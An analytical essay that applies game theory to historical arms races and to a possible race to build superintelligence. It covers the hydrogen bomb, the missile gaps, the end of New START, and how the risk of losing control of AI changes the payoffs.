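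The American test seems to have spurred on the Soviet project. A month later Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, told his scientists to "marshal every effort", in a memo printed in Physics Today. But Beria thought the Americans had tested something like the bomb his scientists were already building, so the memo is poor evidence that the test led them to a better design. This does not much change York's worst case, which already assumes that the Soviet Union would succeed in 1955.

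Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it ignored politics. If a president had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough, the president would have suffered enormous political damage. The loss from holding back alone may therefore have been much larger for Truman than for the country. Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that the mistake was not offering him a third based on the Fermi-Rabi pledge, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests that each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory.

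Building was probably the Soviet Union's best choice whatever the United States did, though the main evidence is one well-placed man's judgement. There is much stronger evidence that the United States built because it expected the Soviet Union to build. Whether the race was a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether Stalin would have preferred a ban to a race, and nobody offered him a ban.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

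In 1950 the Americans were right to expect the Soviet Union to build, but later in the decade they twice expected it to build far more than it did. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, American observers counted 28 new heavy bombers. By the usual account there were only 18, and ten of them flew past twice. In 1956 American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have 800 heavy bombers within about four years. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The analysts then predicted that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

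| | American prediction | Soviet Union had | United States had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, about 1960 | up to 800 | fewer than 200 | more than 500 |
| Intercontinental missiles, autumn 1961 | up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 | about 4 | several dozen |

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. His first intercontinental missile was so clumsy that he deployed only a few and waited for a better one. The Soviet Union therefore largely held back on these missiles for about four years, but the Americans didn't know this, so it didn't slow them down. American spy planes, and later satellites, photographed the bases and showed that the gaps didn't exist. In September 1961 the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

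People who worried about the gaps mostly talked about what would happen if the Soviet Union got ahead, and much less about what the United States would gain by being ahead. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. This sounds like a stag hunt, where a government would be content with fewer weapons but builds more because it suspects its rival of building.

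By late 1961, American leaders knew that the suspected missile gap was false and that they were ahead, but they still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. McNamara argued that missiles take years to build and the Soviet Union could have expanded its force in the meantime. That was reasonable, and the Soviet Union did later expand. But the air force had wanted even more missiles, and many officials valued superiority for its own sake. The fear of a gap explains the speed of the early buildup better than its eventual size. A stag hunt fits the first decisions fairly well, while the later ones look more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least on the American side.

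### Did the Soviet Union build whatever the Americans did?

Harold Brown, secretary of defence under Jimmy Carter from 1977 to 1981, gave the best-known summary of what came next. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* gives it as "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." Other versions leave out "even more", which changes the meaning from a rival that speeds up to exploit restraint to one that builds at its own pace.

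The retired official who quotes Brown in the memoirs backs up the remark with numbers. The United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600 missiles and 62 submarines. These numbers don't include warheads, which the United States kept adding. From 1970 it put several warheads on many of its missiles, each able to hit a separate target, and the number of warheads in its long-range forces roughly doubled over the decade.

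Spending is a broader test. After inflation, American defence spending fell by about a third between 1968 and 1976, mostly because the Vietnam War was ending. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that Soviet spending grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year for most of that time, so the Soviet Union did keep building while the Americans cut. But in 1983 the agency concluded that Soviet growth had slowed to about 2 per cent a year from 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. American spending was then close to its lowest point of the decade. If the estimates are right, the Soviet Union did not respond to the cuts by building even more. (They are estimates of a budget that the Soviet government kept secret, and the CIA had to revise them more than once.)

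Brown was responsible for both cuts and increases. In 1977, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, he recommended buying five B-1 bombers that year instead of eight and postponing full-scale development of the MX missile, which together would save $440 million. The Carter administration later reversed the decline in defence spending and began the build-up usually associated with Ronald Reagan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017). In an interview with Columbia Magazine, *To Deter and Protect* (2013), Brown made only the milder claim that the Soviets "kept building up their nuclear forces" during the détente of the Nixon years.

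The evidence supports the milder claim. The Soviet Union had reasons to build that did not depend on the latest American budget. Its leaders had been badly outgunned in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and didn't want that to happen again. They also faced a hostile China, and their weapons industry wanted orders. The last two reasons count towards b, the benefit of building that doesn't depend on the main rival. So building was probably the Soviet Union's dominant strategy in these years, although a slow response to the American build-up of the early 1960s would look much the same.

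This could have been either a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. The arms control treaties of 1972 suggest that, for at least some weapons, Soviet leaders preferred mutual limits to a race. Even if they were certain to build, the United States should have built too only if P > S, and for one kind of weapon the American government decided that P was not greater than S.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 the two countries signed a convention banning the weapons. The convention came into force in 1975 and had no system of inspection.

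The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme. From 1973 it set up a network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian work. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

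To judge this outcome for the United States, we should compare holding back alone (S), the worst outcome in the table, with building as well (P). Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to American power. The weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. An American programme also had an unusual drawback, because it would help to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon that could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had more to lose than to gain if such a weapon spread.

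Suppose the total cost of building, including the risk of spreading the technology, is 3 for the United States, and g and l are each 1. If the Soviet Union holds back, the United States gets 0 by holding back and −2 by building. If the Soviet Union builds, the United States gets −1 by holding back and −3 by building. The United States has reason to want a treaty, since it gets 0 rather than −1 if both hold back. But it has no reason to start building if the Soviet Union breaks the treaty.

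This is harmony on the American side, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. The United States gave up the weapons before there was a treaty, and it did not restart its offensive programme when it began to suspect Soviet cheating or when Yeltsin confirmed it. But American officials did not know how large the Soviet programme was until defectors described it from 1989 onwards, so for most of the period they weren't knowingly accepting a risk of that size. The choice also depended on the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The eight advisers who opposed a crash programme for the Super in 1949 had similarly argued that a state with one terrible weapon may not need another. A state without nuclear weapons might have a much larger l.

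The Soviet side is harder to classify. If Soviet leaders believed Nixon, they chose to build when their rival had held back, so T > R for them. But Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans were still working in secret. If the leaders thought so too, they may have built out of fear. The size of the programme and the lies about Sverdlovsk fit either explanation.

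### Did each side misjudge what the other wanted?

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) studied what the two sides in the nuclear arms race wanted. He used survey data from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with public declarations from both countries. He concluded that the race was probably not a prisoner's dilemma, because each side preferred that both disarm but thought the other would most like to be the only one armed. He called this a perceptual dilemma.

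The payoffs used earlier for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma show how it works. Suppose A gets −1 for building alone, 0 if neither side builds, −3 if both do and −10 for holding back alone. A would happily hold back if B did. But A believes that B would get 7 for building alone, and concludes that B will build whatever happens. A therefore builds as well, because −3 is better than −10. B has the same payoffs as A and makes the same mistake. Both end up at −3 when they could have had 0, and each sees the other's weapons as proof that it was right. (The United States and China could make the same mistake about AI.)

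In this situation, a state that holds back first may change its rival's mind. Plous (1987) tested this in an experiment that put some participants in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma. Participants faced either a strategy that matched their moves from the start or one that cooperated unconditionally for a period before matching. Matching from the start kept the competition going in both games. Starting with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

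That makes sense, because someone in a perceptual dilemma already wants to hold back and only needs a reason to think the other side does too. But a participant in an experiment risks very little by trusting an opponent, while a government that disarmed first might lose a war.

The American public seems to have had a similar combination of views. The Christian Science Monitor's *The public, the President, the arms race* reported a 1982 poll in which Americans favoured an immediate bilateral nuclear freeze by nearly three to one, though most were also sure that the Soviet Union would violate it. Australians, including members of parliament, soldiers and peace campaigners, answered similar questions about the superpowers, and their answers more often described a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. Those answers show how the rivalry looked from outside, which may be the misperception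 that Plous described.

A more serious problem is that people can easily say they prefer disarmament when they don't. A senator who wanted the United States to be the only nuclear power would have good reason to hide it in a survey, and hardly any government would admit to such a goal. The Soviet government signed the biological weapons convention and then built the weapons in secret. The Soviet half of Plous's survey also relied on people who were not Soviet leaders. And if Sakharov was right about Stalin, Americans in 1950 who thought the Soviet Union would exploit their restraint were not mistaken. Soviet leaders' preferences might have changed by the 1980s, but Plous's evidence for this is weak.

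A government's response to a rival's visible sacrifice is better evidence. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to stop as well. The Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987, but the United States kept testing throughout. American officials said that the Soviet Union had rushed through its own tests beforehand and that a ban would be hard to verify. But they also said that the United States needed tests to keep its nuclear weapons reliable and up to date for as long as it depended on them. That reason would apply even if the Soviet Union stopped for good and could prove it. The American position on nuclear testing in the mid-1980s therefore looks more like deadlock than a perceptual dilemma.

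## How have rivals limited weapons that each had reason to build?

Even if building weapons is a state's best choice in any single year, holding back may serve it better over twenty years, because its rival can punish it later for building. Nash made this point about the RAND experiment. Whether the threat of punishment is enough to stop a state from building depends on how much it cares about the later years and how quickly its rival would find out.

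### How much the future has to matter

Suppose both states follow the plan Nash described, in which each holds back until the other builds and then builds forever. Let d be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to a state now, so that a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth d², and so on. The value of d is below 1 because governments care less about the distant future and because the rivalry might end before later rounds.

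If A always holds back, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. If A builds, it gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In Grace's game, T is 9, R is 0 and P is −1, so the weight must be at least 0.9. If a round lasts a year, a government exactly meets this minimum when it cares equally about every year but sees a one in ten chance each year that the contest will end.

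In terms of the four quantities used earlier, the threshold is 1 − (k − b)/g. An expensive weapon is therefore easier to limit, because each side saves more by avoiding the race. If the cost of building in Grace's game rose from 1 to 5, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The threshold doesn't depend on l, the loss from being the only one without the weapon. That loss matters a great deal to a state deciding whether to trust its rival, but it doesn't change what the state would gain by cheating.

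This calculation assumes that B notices the cheating after one round. If it takes B n rounds, A collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

| Rounds before the rival responds | Weight needed if building costs 1 | Weight needed if building costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

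Take a government with a weight of 0.95 and a building cost of 1. If its rival would respond after one year, cheating brings in 9 and then costs it 19 in later years, so it holds back. If the rival would take five years, cheating brings in about 41 and costs about 15, so it cheats. The government is no more aggressive in one case than in the other. Quick detection therefore does much of the work that trust would otherwise have to do. (What counts is the time until the rival has responded, so a rival that notices at once but dithers for five years is no better off.)

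The argument also requires a later round in which cheating can be punished. If both sides know that the contest will end after ten rounds, nobody can punish building in the tenth, so both will build then. Since both will build in the tenth round anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real rivalries seldom have a known last year, but a weapon could let a cheater win outright before its rival responds. Fearon argued that the threat of punishment then fails, because a conquered state can't retaliate.

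Even when the weight is high enough, two states may keep building, because building forever is also an equilibrium. A treaty can get both to stop at the same time.

### Four attempts

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Japan could have three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The treaty provided for no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it needed none because a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide. Spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it could fight. They might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but governments thought that mattered little. The powers then competed in building cruisers, which they did not limit in number until 1930. Japan announced in 1934 that it would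 leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. Both sides checked compliance by satellite. A proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The freeze covered launchers but not warheads, so each side could still put more warheads on each missile. Both sides kept roughly to the SALT limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

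The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on trucks that could move at night to avoid satellites, so the two sides agreed to inspections. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty required. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

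New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads each on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged data on where their weapons were. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the treaty left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of the new types that President Putin had announced. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would stay within the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

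Reagan justified abandoning the SALT limits largely by citing Soviet violations, and the United States left the INF Treaty saying that the Russian missile violated it. But Japan openly withdrew from the naval treaty, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty, so an agreement can end without cheating. The calculation above assumes that the payoffs never change, but over ten or thirty years they did. By 2002, for example, the United States saw a benefit in missile defence that had nothing to do with Russia, which increased b.

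In the INF case, the United States also took five years to go from accusation to withdrawal. With Grace's numbers, a delay that long requires a weight of 0.98. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American research institute, argues that such delays are typical because Washington is so keen to protect the arms control process that it avoids acting on violations and keeps to agreements its opponents have broken. If so, better satellites and more inspectors won't help much, because the delay comes after detection.

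### Why there are so few agreements

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. This small number is odd if quick detection is enough to make restraint worthwhile, because a state can always make itself easier to watch by letting inspectors in, and inspections cost almost nothing compared with an arms race.

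Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors learn too much. A visit to check that a base has no banned missiles also reveals how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating quickly, but not so much that their side would do better to use what it has learned and attack, or to start building. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

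In their model, this conflict is the whole problem. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was building, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, A would learn of any cheating at once and respond just as slowly as it would have done without an agreement. A would be no worse off for having signed, and until then both would have saved the cost of building. (The model lets only one side build, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.)

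Their most striking case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, largely to protect Saddam Hussein's personal security. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that ran his bodyguards, while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. To prove that it had suspended its programmes, Iraq would have had to help its enemies. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and this suspicion contributed to the war of 2003.

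Britain had a milder version of the problem between the world wars. It resisted inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have exposed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had seen the shortage.

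The INF negotiations show how changing the method of inspection can help rivals agree on limits. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept this either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into their most secret factories. The two sides later agreed to much narrower inspections. At the one Soviet factory that inspectors watched continuously, they could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of the others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States thought it would catch enough of them.

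This fits the theory, but Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, so a change in what Soviet leaders wanted could also explain the agreement. Vaynman's later book gives more weight to such politics. A state that is sure its rival would cheat doesn't bother to negotiate. When upheaval in the rival's government makes the state less sure, an agreement becomes worth the risk if it includes strong inspections. By 1987 American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant what they said, while Soviet advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's political troubles for signs of a change in American policy.

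Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a total ban, because secretly building ten extra weapons gains a state little when its rival has a hundred but a great deal when its rival has none.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Inspectors' work is harder when a weapon looks like something civilians use. A battleship was easy to tell from a cargo ship, but in the 1920s a government could convert airliners into bombers, so rivals who counted its military aircraft learned little about how many it could have a year later.

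Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so a satellite photograph of a rocket on a pad did not show what the rocket was for. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. Better satellites were one reason SALT succeeded where the freeze proposal of 1964 had failed, and this clearer difference between missiles and space rockets was another.

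Rivals may still be able to agree to limit a weapon that resembles civilian goods if inspectors can visit without learning much else. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only someone inside can tell which it is doing. Many countries still admit international inspectors to their nuclear plants. These plants are usually separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

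Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is used almost everywhere and its military version is hard to tell from its civilian one. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. The superpowers tried several times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Close inspection might have settled such disputes, but by then the American armed forces relied on satellites for navigation, communications and spying, and the Reagan administration considered the risk of disclosing their secrets unacceptable. AI software seems to have both problems, although Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence would have neither problem.

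### After New START

When New START expired, the United States and Russia had no limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wanted a new agreement that included China. As of December 2026, no negotiations were under way with either country.

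Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing weapons.

The American defence department estimated that China's nuclear warheads numbered in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and it expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have several thousand, including those in storage, but China's growth already makes an agreement between them harder to keep.

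Suppose Russia wants as many warheads as the United States, and the United States wants as many as Russia and China combined. They can't both succeed while China has any warheads. When China had 200, the difference was small enough to ignore. If China has 1,000, the United States would want 1,000 more than Russia. Russia would try to catch up, and the United States would then want more.

China also makes restraint between the United States and Russia harder to sustain. In the game between those two, b includes whatever the United States gains by having more weapons to deter China. With Grace's numbers, raising b from 0 to 0.5 raises the weight that the United States must put on the future for restraint to hold from 0.9 to 0.95. If b is greater than 1, the United States would rather build than accept a ban shared with Russia alone, and no Russian threat to retaliate can change that. Retaliation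 is also less precise with three players, because an American build-up meant as an answer to China threatens Russia just as much.

None of this follows if a state needs only enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back. Jervis's argument about submarines implies that such a state could ignore much of the growth of China's arsenal. The difficulty arises when a state wants to match the others' numbers, or to be able to destroy their weapons before they can use them.

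A treaty among the United States, Russia and China would have to set how many weapons each could have. Limits at the present numbers would keep China behind, and equal limits would require very deep American and Russian cuts. China has consistently refused talks on three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump told Fox News on the day of the summit that the Chinese would ask him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their build-up, and that this was hard for him to do. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that Xi's statement before the meeting didn't repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. That could be a small opening or just an omission. The naval treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent for unequal limits, because Japan accepted the smaller share, resented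 it, and left.

### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

Sceptics think states agree to give up only weapons they no longer want. The strategist Colin Gray argued in a 1992 book, subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, that arms control was bound to fail between the rivals who most needed it. NIPP's paper, which cites Gray, also expresses doubt that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. On this view, successful treaties come from games of harmony, where each side would have held back anyway.

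Some agreements may have limited weapons that a government no longer wanted to build. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers several years before it agreed to freeze them in 1972. In 1976 it closed the only missile defence site it had built, within months of completing it, although the ABM Treaty allowed it to keep the site. Governments also use treaties to hold back a rival in areas where it is ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration sought advantage in the ABM negotiations as well as stability and disarmament. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

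Even a state that insists on staying ahead can gain from a treaty, since, as Coe and Vaynman observe, it should want its lead as cheaply as possible. A lead of 2,000 weapons to 1,000 costs far more than a lead of 200 to 100 and may be worth no more. The desire to stay ahead therefore doesn't by itself explain why rivals so rarely agree to compete with fewer weapons.

The sceptic's claim also becomes impossible to test if signing a treaty counts as proof that a state no longer wanted the weapon. Testing it requires evidence of what each state would have built without the treaty, such as unfinished weapons, plans that depended on what the rival did, and what the states did once the limits ended.

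The naval treaty seems to have kept the United States and Japan from building battleships that both wanted. The United States gave up a battleship that was about three-quarters complete. In 1937, less than a year after the limits lapsed, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. But Congress was already reluctant in 1922 to pay for the whole American fleet, so some of the planned ships would probably not have been built even without the treaty.

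The INF Treaty is a better example. In 1979 NATO, the American-led alliance, decided to put new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones, and offered at the same time to negotiate. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States began to deploy them in 1983. It removed them only after the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles too. The United States was therefore willing to go without the missiles only if the Soviet Union did too, which is different from giving up a weapon it had no use for. It is less clear whether Gorbachev still wanted the Soviet missiles, but he destroyed more than 1,800 of them.

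Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, claims only that arms control agreements arguably stopped the nuclear race from getting worse. The end of New START will help to test this. The United States and Russia can both load more warheads onto missiles they already have. If either does so now that it is free to, the treaty was probably preventing a buildup that country wanted. If neither does, that would be only weak evidence that the treaty made little difference, since each may be holding back for fear that the other would follow.

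## What happens to the argument when the thing built may destroy its builder?

In the arms-race argument, a state gains by building if its rival holds back. This is plausible for a battleship or a bomb, because the owner normally keeps control of the weapon. But if the builders of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all fields, lose control of it, it could destroy them along with their rivals. As Grace wrote in Time in 2023, the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Whether building alone is worth the risk therefore depends on how likely disaster is, and on how bad it would be compared with what the state could gain.

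### A game in which building can destroy both sides

The AI Impacts essay that contains Grace's arms-race game also describes a "suicide race". The numbers are the same, except that if either side builds, each side loses all ten units it owns. A side that builds also loses the one unit it spent, so it gets −11 whatever its rival does. A side that holds back while its rival builds gets −10. Holding back is therefore better by 11 if the rival holds back and by 1 if the rival builds. This makes it a harmony game, in which having a rival gives neither side a reason to build.

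Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace adds a third game in which there is a 50 per cent chance of destruction if either side builds. If both sides survive, the payoffs are those of the original arms race. Each payoff in the third game is an expected payoff, an average weighted by probability, and is halfway between the payoffs in the other two games.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
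| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

This is a stag hunt because A does better to match B's choice, getting 0 instead of −1 if B holds back and −6 instead of −10 if B builds.

The same calculation works for any chance of destruction, d. A state that builds alone gets 9 if both sides survive and −11 if they don't, which averages 9 − 20d. If both build, each gets −1 if they survive and −11 if they don't, which averages −1 − 10d. A state that holds back alone gets −10 either way, because it loses everything to its rival or to the disaster.

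| Chance of destruction | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | −3 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | −7 | 0 | −9 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 0.95 | −10 | 0 | −10.5 | −10 | Harmony |

If its rival does not build, a state does better by building only while 9 − 20d is above zero, which means while d is below 0.45. If the rival does build, building remains the better choice until d reaches 0.9. Between those two values, a state should build only if it expects its rival to build.

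Grace warns that all these numbers are made up and that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of some research. In this game, destruction also costs a state exactly as much as losing to its rival. If destruction cost 100 instead of 10, the stag hunt would begin at a risk of about 8 per cent instead of 45. The upper limit would stay at 90 per cent, because a state whose rival is building faces the same chance of destruction whether or not it joins in. (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that in a race to AI, the point at which a player deploys doesn't depend on how costly a disaster would be.)

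### How bad is catastrophe compared with winning?

Vaughn Papenhausen, the philosophy teacher who wrote *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, leaves out the cost of building and lets catastrophe be much worse than defeat. The model makes four assumptions:

- The winner of the race gains W, and the loser loses the same amount.
- If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first.
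- The winner loses control of its AI with probability q. Both sides then get D, which is a large negative number.
- If neither side builds, nothing happens.

The payoffs follow directly:

T = (1 − q)W + qD, R = 0, P = qD, S = −(1 − q)W + qD

P is simply qD because, if the winner keeps control, each side is as likely to gain W as to lose it. P is greater than S by (1 − q)W, so a state should build if its rival does, unless disaster is certain. Building alone is better than mutual restraint only if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. This means that q must be below

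q* = W/(W + |D|)

Below q*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt.

| How many times worse catastrophe is than winning is good | Risk at which the stag hunt begins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

Hunter Ash argued that deterrence could keep the two sides from building only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold reaches 50 per cent only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. For someone who thinks the end of humanity is at least nine times as bad as beating China is good, the threshold is 10 per cent or less.

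Ash's main fear was losing to a rival whose AI worked as intended. The size of that loss doesn't affect q*, because a state can't lose the race to a rival that is holding back. A worse defeat therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back.

Ash also argued that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that the comparison with firing favours restraint. In its example, a state that alone launches a nuclear attack gets −2, because the victim can retaliate. If both attack, each gets −4, and a state that is attacked without having attacked gets −5. Neither side wants to fire unless it expects the other to, so firing nuclear weapons is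 itself a stag hunt.

The assumption of even odds matters. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one country has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first. If nobody loses control, a race is worth 0.4W to that country on average. If the risk of catastrophe is below about 4 per cent, the country prefers a race to a ban that binds both sides. It then has deadlock preferences, even though its rival would prefer the ban. Between 4 and 10 per cent, it would accept a ban but cheat if it could.

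### When holding back means going more slowly

In the games so far, nobody gets a superintelligence if both sides hold back. In two other models, a side that holds back keeps working, but more carefully.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economic and military thinking in place of people. Each country either works at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller but still positive payoff, B. If the two countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose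 c, which stands for everything that might go wrong.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, the game is a stag hunt. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, that gain is 20, so the game is a stag hunt only if c is above 20.

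| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | 70 | 50 |
| Neither accelerates (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 50 | 30 |
| Stays at baseline alone (S) | 30 | 10 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The model doesn't show which column describes our situation, although the report's title suggests a settled answer. Holding back is never dominant, however large the harm c is, because both countries suffer it as soon as either accelerates. A country whose rival has accelerated therefore does better to accelerate too and improve its own chance of being first.

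Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer contest, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait. The game can then stop being a stag hunt. In the column where c is 30, accelerating alone makes a country 10 worse off when AGI arrives. But if there is a 10 per cent chance of arrival in each round, the country can expect about nine rounds of ordinary earnings first, so it will still accelerate if doing so earns it more than about 1.1 extra per round. A country or company could therefore keep racing for the earnings from ordinary AI, even if it thought that racing would leave it worse off when AGI arrived.

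*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing and pausing, in which racing makes a state faster but risks catastrophe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, and both sides lose C in a catastrophe. In the harshest version, where the winner takes everything, losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0. Another parameter sets how far luck can override speed. At the paper's first value, 0.1, a racing state has an 82 per cent chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses.

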